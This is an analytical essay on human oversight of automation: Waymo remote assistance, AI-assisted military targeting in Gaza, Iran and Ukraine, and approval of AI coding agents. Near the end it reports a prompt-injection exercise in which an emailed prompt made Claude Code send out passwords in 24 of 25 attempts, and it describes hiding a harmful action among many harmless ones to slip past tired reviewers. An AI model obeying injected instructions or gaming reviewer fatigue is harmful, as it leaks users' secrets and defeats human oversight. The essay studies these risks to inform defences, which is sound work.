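Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, including any that are parked or charging. Whether this is enough depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes.

Researchers who study how people control several robots call the number one person can manage the *fan-out*. They estimate it from *neglect time*, for which a machine can work without attention, and *interaction time*, for which a person has to attend to it:

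vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a car runs for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, the fan-out is 10 / 1 + 1 = 11. The operator has time to help ten other cars while the first runs by itself.

This works only if each request arrives after the previous one is finished. If all 11 arrive together, the last car waits 10 minutes and the average wait is 5. Random variation also causes queues. In a standard queueing model with the same average times, each of the 11 cars waits about 2 minutes for 1 minute of help. With 6 cars, the wait falls to about 40 seconds, but the operator is idle nearly half the time, and a company that wants quick answers has to pay for that idle time.

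The formula also treats neglect time as a fixed property of the car, but it depends on the surroundings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars normally send one request an hour and each takes 30 seconds. The fan-out is 60 / 0.5 + 1 = 121, so one person for every 43 cars is more than enough. Then suppose something makes every car in a city send a request after 5 minutes. The fan-out drops to 5 / 0.5 + 1 = 11, and 70 agents can support only 770 cars. Normal requests from other cities would lower that number further.

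Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo answered that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software's performance, since the software resolves most of them before a person replies. That is a fair point about performance, but regulators would still need the number, especially its peak, to judge whether there are enough staff.

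### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to steer around them.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a surge in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the mobile phone networks that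 remote help depended on were also failing.

It is sensible for one car to stop at a dark junction and check with a person, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can block a city. Axios points out that in an earthquake or fire, they might block emergency vehicles. The stalled cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

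Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then began updating the whole fleet to give cars more information about regional power cuts. This should let them cross dark junctions with fewer requests, since a better rule would in effect replace many small approvals. The update is probably more reliable than hiring enough people for the worst day of the year, but it is designed for power cuts, and the next surge in requests may have a different cause.

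Zoox limits demand instead. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Offering fewer rides helps when requests for help build up gradually, but it helps less in a sudden emergency, when the cars that need help are already on the road.

### Are driverless cars safer?

In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers and found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, Waymo took part in both comparisons, and the results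 depend heavily on how closely the human drivers' roads and conditions match those of its cars.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, so one or two fatal crashes more or fewer would change the comparison greatly. For smaller companies, even serious injuries are too rare to support a comparison. Nuro reports no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles, which is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have the same record.

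The crash figures measure the combined result of software, operational limits and remote help, so they can't show how much the remote staff contribute. They also leave out failures that injure nobody, such as blocking a junction or passing a school bus with children nearby. Waymo can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a serious problem with school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another violation in Austin on 25 March 2026, months after the recall. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to publish its final report.

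## Target approval in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The remote agent who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was in the loop, because the car was waiting for the agent's answer. Militaries use the same arrangement when software proposes people and buildings to bomb and an officer must approve each strike. But an officer without the time or means to examine a target is in the loop in name only. Israeli soldiers have described this happening on a large scale in Gaza, although the Israeli military disputes much of their account.

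### What the officers said about Lavender

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel and killed around 1,200 people. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day, and its military decided to target Hamas's lowest-ranking fighters as well as its commanders. In earlier wars, intelligence officers had confirmed a commander's rank and found out where he lived and when he was home before a strike on his house. They could do this for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of fighters, whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

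*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, describes the software that made the longer list possible. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.

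About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the list without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. Because the armed groups have no women, he checked only that the target was a man, and hearing a voice was enough. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered the family home. Officers also had to consider how many civilians the strike might kill.

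If 10 per cent of the whole list was wrong, it included about 3,700 people who did not belong to either group. A sample of 300 would put the true error rate between roughly 7 and 13 per cent, but only for the threshold the officers were using when they drew the sample. B. said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that police and civil defence workers then began to appear on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 27,000 names is 10 per cent wrong, and that a lower threshold adds 10,000 names, of which 40 per cent are wrong. The error rate for the whole list would rise to 18 per cent, and the earlier sample would not reveal the increase.

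The check that B. described could catch few of these errors because, he said, most of them arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If one in five of the 3,700 people was a woman, checking for men would remove 740 names and leave 2,960. Listening to each voice for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would not improve the result if the officer was only checking whether it was a man's.

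### What the military denies

In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said the database was not a list of people its forces could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and verify that it is lawful.

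The denial of prediction is hard to accept as it stands. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The software was trained on data about a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status was unknown. It identified traits the known militants shared, then scored everyone else by how closely they resembled those militants.

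A book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, suggests that such a resemblance might consist of, for example, being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Frequent changes of address might be unusual enough to mean something in peacetime, but they mean very little once bombing has driven much of the population from their homes. The criteria that the Army's Patriot system used to recognise missiles were similarly unsuited to conditions in the air over Iraq.

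Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers told the newspaper that verification varied between units. Some units confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military said that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Its account of its rules is compatible with much of what the officers said, because directives can require an examination that some units skip.

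The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a name from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war, according to two people familiar with the work. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male, as B. had told Abraham. The military said that an officer approves every recommendation and that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

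Three news organisations have therefore heard broadly the same story. They name few of their sources, so some may have spoken to more than one organisation, though the Times interviewed so many people that its account is unlikely to depend on Abraham's six sources. The 20-second figure is weaker evidence because it is one officer's description of his own work. Nobody has published the sample behind the 10 per cent figure. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the software, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the military's systems.

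The best-documented change was to the limit on civilian deaths rather than to the use of Lavender. The Times reviewed military records and reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. Within that limit, an officer could approve a strike on a junior fighter's home without asking anyone more senior. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and they could rarely risk ten or more deaths. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that they remained lawful and that it weighs each strike individually.

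### How long does a reviewer have?

The average time available to examine a target is

time per item = reviewers × hours / items.

If "dozens" means 60 names a day, B.'s figure of 20 seconds per name comes to 20 minutes of work. An eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per name. He presumably had other duties, such as locating people and planning strikes, but a lack of time can't by itself explain why the check was so short, and the procedure didn't require anything more.

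The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, together they worked 72,000 hours in 30 days, or nearly two hours for each of 37,000 names. The actual time per name must have been much lower, because the centre also handled buildings and tunnels and not everyone there reviewed names. Even a tenth of that two-hour figure would have been about 12 minutes, enough to listen to a phone call or read a short file.

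The same formula applies to the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. They used Maven Smart System, command software that helps select targets, made by the American company Palantir. One person reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time for 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. But a military has more than one reviewer and can examine many targets before a war begins. The table uses invented numbers for the reviewers and for the targets vetted before the war.

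| Reviewers on duty | Targets vetted earlier | Targets left for the day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 900 | 100 | 12 hours |

Reviewers could therefore have spent a moment or half a day on each of this number of targets. An average vetting time can also mislead. Vetting at the Israeli target centre took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. If 90 targets out of 100 get three minutes each and the other 10 get five hours each, the average is about 33 minutes.

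When targets are vetted in advance, the facts can change between the review and the strike, a risk that the table leaves out. On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause and that Maven's part in the strike remains uncertain. If the data was out of date, a reviewer could have spent 12 hours on the target and still approved it, unless they checked what the building was currently used for.

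This happened in Gaza over much shorter periods. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

Judging the quality of review requires knowing what information the reviewers could see, how recent it was, and how many targets they rejected. A low number of rejections is ambiguous on its own, because it could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are careless. A military could tell which by running an exercise that mixes targets it knows to be wrong with genuine ones. If reviewers approve 45 out of 50 planted errors, their review offers little protection, however long it takes.

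### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran (summarised in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

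Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had written it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was commercial. It is also unclear why the officials looked again. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement of how China would have reacted.

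Several people could have stopped this operation before those officials did. They were in the loop and may have read the report carefully, but it looked like any other, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* writes that they treated it as regular intelligence. The second use of AI was in this respect as harmful as the first, because it removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious. Israeli commanders had the same difficulty because the reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official told The Washington Post that even the person who prepared the report might not have known.

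Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without asking where they came from. AI makes it easier to be confident in a claim and harder to see its source. Labelling reports that involve AI might help for a while, but if most reports carry the label, readers will learn to ignore it, as they do with alarms. Attaching the ship's manifest would be more useful, since a sceptical reader could check the conclusion against it.

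The late check succeeded partly because boarding a ship is slow, so officials could call it off while the aircraft were on their way. A missile fired because of the same report would have left them much less time.

### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, a person may be ready to approve an attack but unable to send commands to the weapon. Small attack drones send video to an operator and receive commands by radio, and both sides jam these signals. Jamming is a particular problem near the target, so some drones fly the last stage by themselves. The operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's software tracks it and steers towards it after the link fails.

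At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the operator notices during those seconds that the vehicle is an ambulance, a command to abort will not reach the drone. The operator is in the loop when the target is chosen but not during the drone's final approach, much like a pilot who has launched an AMRAAM missile. This is a modest step towards autonomy, because a person has seen that particular vehicle moments before the attack.

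Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) claims that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. The short news item makes this claim in part of one sentence and gives no date, place or target for any such strike. The claim is also about what the drones can do, and soldiers may not often use that ability. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief is more cautious, saying that full autonomy "remains rare" and that most systems use autonomy for steering through jamming, final guidance or avoiding collisions. It doesn't document a specific strike on a target that no person had chosen either. It is plausible that such strikes have happened, but these accounts are poor evidence of how many.

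Ukraine's use of supervised and approved systems is clearer. Its Octopus interceptor drone can find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. For strikes on ground targets, the Avengers platform searches video and flags up to 12,000 Russian assets a week, and people decide which to strike. At that rate, one person working day and night would have 50 seconds for each asset, while 40 people on duty at all times would have about 34 minutes. Ukraine doesn't have the ammunition to strike everything Avengers flags, so people have to choose between targets, which may encourage them to examine the better ones properly.

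### Should a person approve every attack?

The case for human approval begins with the attacker's legal duties before firing. Human Rights Watch stresses that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, and require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and take all feasible precautions. A score based on a person's resemblance to fighters reverses that presumption unless somebody looks for evidence about the individual. A reviewer may also recognise things the software's developers did not anticipate, such as a school's new playground. Requiring approval also prevents the weapon from firing while the reviewer is unsure.

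Approval also limits how many attacks a military can carry out. Sariel complained in his book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, boasted that software had raised production from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The bottleneck is useful for anyone worried about civilians, because it forces commanders to choose among targets or add reviewers. If every target needs two hours of one person's time, 20 people on duty around the clock can approve at most 240 strikes a day. To strike 1,000, a commander would have to put 84 reviewers on duty or decide which 240 targets mattered most. Requiring an officer only to click "approve" doesn't impose this limit, so an approval rule needs a minimum standard of examination to achieve much.

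British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor summarised in June 2026. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". If two armies have similar drones but only one must keep a radio link to each of its drones, the other can defeat many of that army's attacks by jamming the links. The Cipher Brief writes that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, which is a strong reason to let drones operate with fewer people near the front.

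The case for supervised autonomy is even stronger in air defence. When dozens of drones approach a city, a person who has to approve each interception may let some through, and people on the ground will die. The Cipher Brief therefore recommends supervised autonomy for fast defensive engagements and human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions.

That division seems right, and it shows that the argument from speed hardly applies to much of the targeting in Gaza. A man asleep at home with his family poses no threat that must be stopped within 20 seconds. Some targets do move quickly, such as a rocket launcher changing position, but most names on Lavender's list were those of junior fighters. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks by saying that in war a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. That is a judgment about how much effort a possible civilian's life is worth,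 made without the pressure of jamming or an incoming missile.

Where jamming is a problem, moving the approval earlier is better than abolishing it. An operator can choose a vehicle while the link still works, and the drone can return or crash harmlessly if it loses sight of that vehicle. Some attacks would fail when a drone free to search for another target might have succeeded. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what is nearby, such as a village or only empty front line.

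Other critics think the main problem is reliance on AI for intelligence, rather than speed. Keating argues that this reliance can lead people to make disastrous decisions even when they have the final say. The officials who received the report on the Chinese ship had hours, perhaps days, but they needed a way to discover that it was false. Automation bias makes the problem worse, but even a sceptic needs something to check the machine's answer against.

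Israel reportedly cut the number of sources needed to confirm a name from two to one. If each source mistakenly confirms 20 per cent of wrong names and the sources err independently, this change lets through five times as many errors. But a second check adds little if it draws on the same information as the first, as on the *Vincennes*.

If the software marks a man because of his phone, and an officer confirms his location from the same phone, neither check establishes who is holding it. Overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas would be much better evidence that he is a member, and a photograph would be much better evidence of whether the phone had changed hands. The Washington Post describes soldiers matching pictures of people in their homes with images of known Hamas members. Some of the soldiers worried, rightly, that a match did not establish that the man was still a member.

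Collecting such evidence takes time. Officers told the Times that tracing the phones of a building's other residents could take more than an hour, and that they often could not do it for low-ranking targets. Extra time is therefore almost useless unless the reviewer can gather information beyond what the software has produced. After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This could catch an old record that conflicts with a newer one in the same system, but if nobody has entered the newer record, the second review will produce the same result as the first.

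## AI software agents: from approving actions to setting limits

Unlike a soldier reviewing targets, who judges one kind of recommendation, a programmer supervising an AI agent may get hundreds of requests a day to run different commands, often in the middle of other work. Companies that sell these agents can record every click, and at least one has used this data to justify relying less on approval and more on limits and automated checks.

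### How an agent works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a cycle in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it.

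Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax. The model requests the file that calculates tax, and the harness supplies it. The model then writes a correction, the harness saves it and runs the shop's tests, and one test fails. The model reads the error message and tries again. An agent that operates a web browser works the same way, except that it receives screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes.

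The harness can pause before any action, so a person can supervise at several points.

| What the person does | What happens if they do nothing | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each command | The agent waits | In the loop for every command |
| Approves a plan | The agent waits, then carries out the plan alone | In the loop for the plan only |
| Watches and interrupts | The agent carries on | On the loop |
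| Sets permissions beforehand | The agent acts within them | Sets the envelope |
| Reads the result | The agent has already acted | Out of the loop for the actions |

Permissions can limit which commands the agent runs, which files it opens, which websites it reaches and how much it spends. Reviewing the finished work can still prevent harm if nothing takes effect until someone accepts it. For example, a programmer can check new code for calculating tax before it goes live in an online shop.

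Some products offer only part of this range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that two browser agents gave users no way to take part while a task was running. Most agents let users stop them, but some lacked fine-grained stop controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

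### What people catch when they approve each command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and published the second figure to explain why it was replacing the requests, so it had a reason to present them as ineffective.

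As with reviews of bombing targets, a low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that most requests are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, but a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on projects set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

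The testers had no files of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own projects may be more careful. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot. The rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. But even the testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, and fewer requests would not make these testers reliable.

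Many users also weaken the approval system. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

### From approving to interrupting

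Experienced users rely less on approval and interrupt the agent more often. In a February 2026 study of Claude Code by Anthropic, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with experience of about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

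Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be supervising better, because they focus on the few moments that need attention.

The same figures would also fit weaker supervision. A user who approves each command can reject a mistaken one, and the rejection doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose a new user gets one approval request per turn and, over 100 turns, rejects 3 requests and interrupts 5 times. An experienced user who has turned the requests off rejects none and interrupts 9 times. The total barely changes, from 8 interventions to 9, but all 9 come after the agent has started to act.

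That delay matters more when a mistake takes effect quickly. If an agent would spend 20 minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, a user who notices after 5 can stop it and save the other 15. If it deletes a database, the deletion may finish before the user has read the command.

Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons as everyone else, they corrected the agent or added context in only about 3 turns out of 100. Judging whether they supervise better would require knowing how many mistakes each group let through.

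Some of the change may reflect preferences users already had. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of Anthropic's study, includes the caveat that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Users who always wanted the agent to act more independently may have taken a while to change the setting.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found somewhat fewer interruptions, in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of Claude Code turns. Users more often waited for the agent to finish and then asked for corrections. Reviewing finished work also has weaknesses. When the agent wrote all the code, changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. Differences between the projects and programmers may explain part of this gap.

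Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls relying on users to interrupt an agent fallible, because they must be technical and attentive enough to notice that it is going off course. This gets harder as agents write more complicated commands and as people run several agents at once.

### When more requests catch fewer mistakes

If each request makes people pay less attention to the next one, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on the number of requests so far:

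r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of requests and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. The chance of catching a dangerous request then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to 50 per cent at the 50th and 20 per cent at the 65th, and remains at 20 per cent after that.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. A program ranks the actions by risk and sends the reviewer requests about the riskiest ones. The table uses Turan's formula with a capacity of 25. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day's requests, and their numbers are invented.

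| Requests | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The best of these policies is to ask about 50 actions. The other 150 include 1 dangerous action, which gets through, but asking about them too would reduce the reviewer's attention so much that 4 more dangerous actions would get through overall. Asking about all 200 is even worse than asking about 20.

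The formula also implies a rule for deciding whether to add a request. Let p be the chance that the action is dangerous, r the reviewer's current chance of catching it, and D the number of dangerous requests still to come. Once the reviewer is past capacity but above the 20 per cent floor, an extra request helps only if

p × r > 0.02 × D.

If r is 80 per cent and 3 dangerous requests are still to come, the request is worth making only if the action has more than a 7.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. For most routine commands, the chance would be far lower.

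Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 deliberately difficult actions, with a language model rating the risk. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64 per cent of the actions, which let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones. Asking about every action let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, the best policy let through 22 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when asking about every action.

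These results come from a simulation with no human participants. Turan chose the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the main result follows from it. The formula also leaves out rest, although reviewers presumably recover some attention during a break.

The Anthropic experiment supports the assumption that reviewers catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as requests accumulate, but not the assumption that they catch all of them at first. Suppose the reviewer in the table instead catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. Asking about 20, 50 or 200 actions would then let through about 9.0, 8.5 or 9.2 of the 10 dangerous ones. Asking about 50 is still the best choice, but the number makes little difference because the reviewer misses most dangerous actions in every case. A company that wants approval to work therefore has to send fewer requests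 and make each one easier to judge.

Setting limits also means deciding which approval requests to keep, and people may disagree about that. Turan had a language model judge 125 actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the most pragmatic called 87 safe.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful one through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that sent 26 per cent stopped it every time until there were about 100 harmless actions, but an attacker can get past this protection by adding more.

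### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

Approving a command takes some understanding of what it will do, and a supervisor may lose that understanding over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As Bainbridge argued about industrial plants, people lose the skills they hand over to a machine. Someone who lets an agent do the work has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt a first answer. Beginners may never learn enough to judge the agent's work. People can spend much of the week with an agent. Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

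There is still little evidence that this is happening to people who supervise agents. Mitchell and her co-authors rely mostly on research into other uses of automation and AI, and on programmers' accounts of their own experience. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that a programmer can no longer spot a bad command. Their slogan is also a little too strong. The skill fades because people stop doing the work, so a programmer who still writes half the code might keep the skill while supervising an agent that writes the rest.

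Poorly considered approvals can also change how often an agent asks. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often its user wants to be consulted. When a simulated user approved 95 per cent of requests, the system inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and stopped asking about low-risk plans. It can't distinguish a user who wants fewer check-ins from one who approves requests because they are tired. It still asked about security-sensitive files regardless of the user's preferences, which limits the damage if the inference is wrong.

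Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi sort their remedies into six groups:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent presents a batch of related changes for review together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer misses |
| Training and exercises | The user regularly does the same work without AI |
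| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer is somebody who gains nothing from approval |

Some of these remedies interfere with each other. If writing down a judgement takes a minute, a programmer with 100 requests a day would spend more than an hour and a half on it, and would probably start writing the same thing every time. Friction is practical only after another measure has cut the number of requests. Monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as acknowledged in the paper, and a reviewer who knows that review time is measured can wait 30 seconds before clicking.

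Careful review is harder to fake when some of the proposed actions contain planted errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting such errors and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The system blocks the planted actions, so approving one does no harm. If a reviewer approves nearly all of them, the agent is in practice more autonomous than described in the company's policy.

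Mitchell and her co-authors answer three objections, the first of which is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The increase in interruptions among experienced users could mean that they have adapted, or that they now react later.

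Better explanations and records seem unlikely to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, users rarely read them closely, and no interface can fix an employer's demand for too much work. A clearer description of what a command will destroy could still help a great deal, since fresh testers miss five out of six dangerous commands.

The last objection is that agents will become reliable enough not to need supervision. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that nobody has shown this, and that training agents on the approvals of tired users might make the agents worse. But the objection has some merit, because poor supervision does less harm if agents rarely make mistakes. The harm also depends on how much damage a mistake can do. Anthropic writes that its progress in training and safeguards has made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access.

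### Limiting what the agent can reach

A *sandbox* is an environment in which an agent can reach only listed resources, such as one folder and a few websites. The operating system enforces these limits, so they work even if the user is asleep. Like a broker's automatic trading limit, a sandbox can block an action without identifying the reason for it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections. An agent with open network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, and an agent that can alter any file could change the system to escape the network restrictions. With both restrictions in place, Claude Code can run most commands without asking permission, and asks when it needs access to something outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 per cent.

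Users should also find it easier to take the remaining requests seriously, because a larger share of them will be dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 2 of them dangerous, and both dangerous ones involve something outside the sandbox. If the sandbox makes 84 of the safe requests unnecessary, 2 of the remaining 16 are dangerous, which is 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 50.

Limits can also protect people from harmful instructions they give unknowingly. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude Code to send passwords and keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee for approval would have offered little protection, because the employee had just given Claude the instruction. A sandbox that blocked the outside address would have prevented the passwords and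 keys from being sent there.

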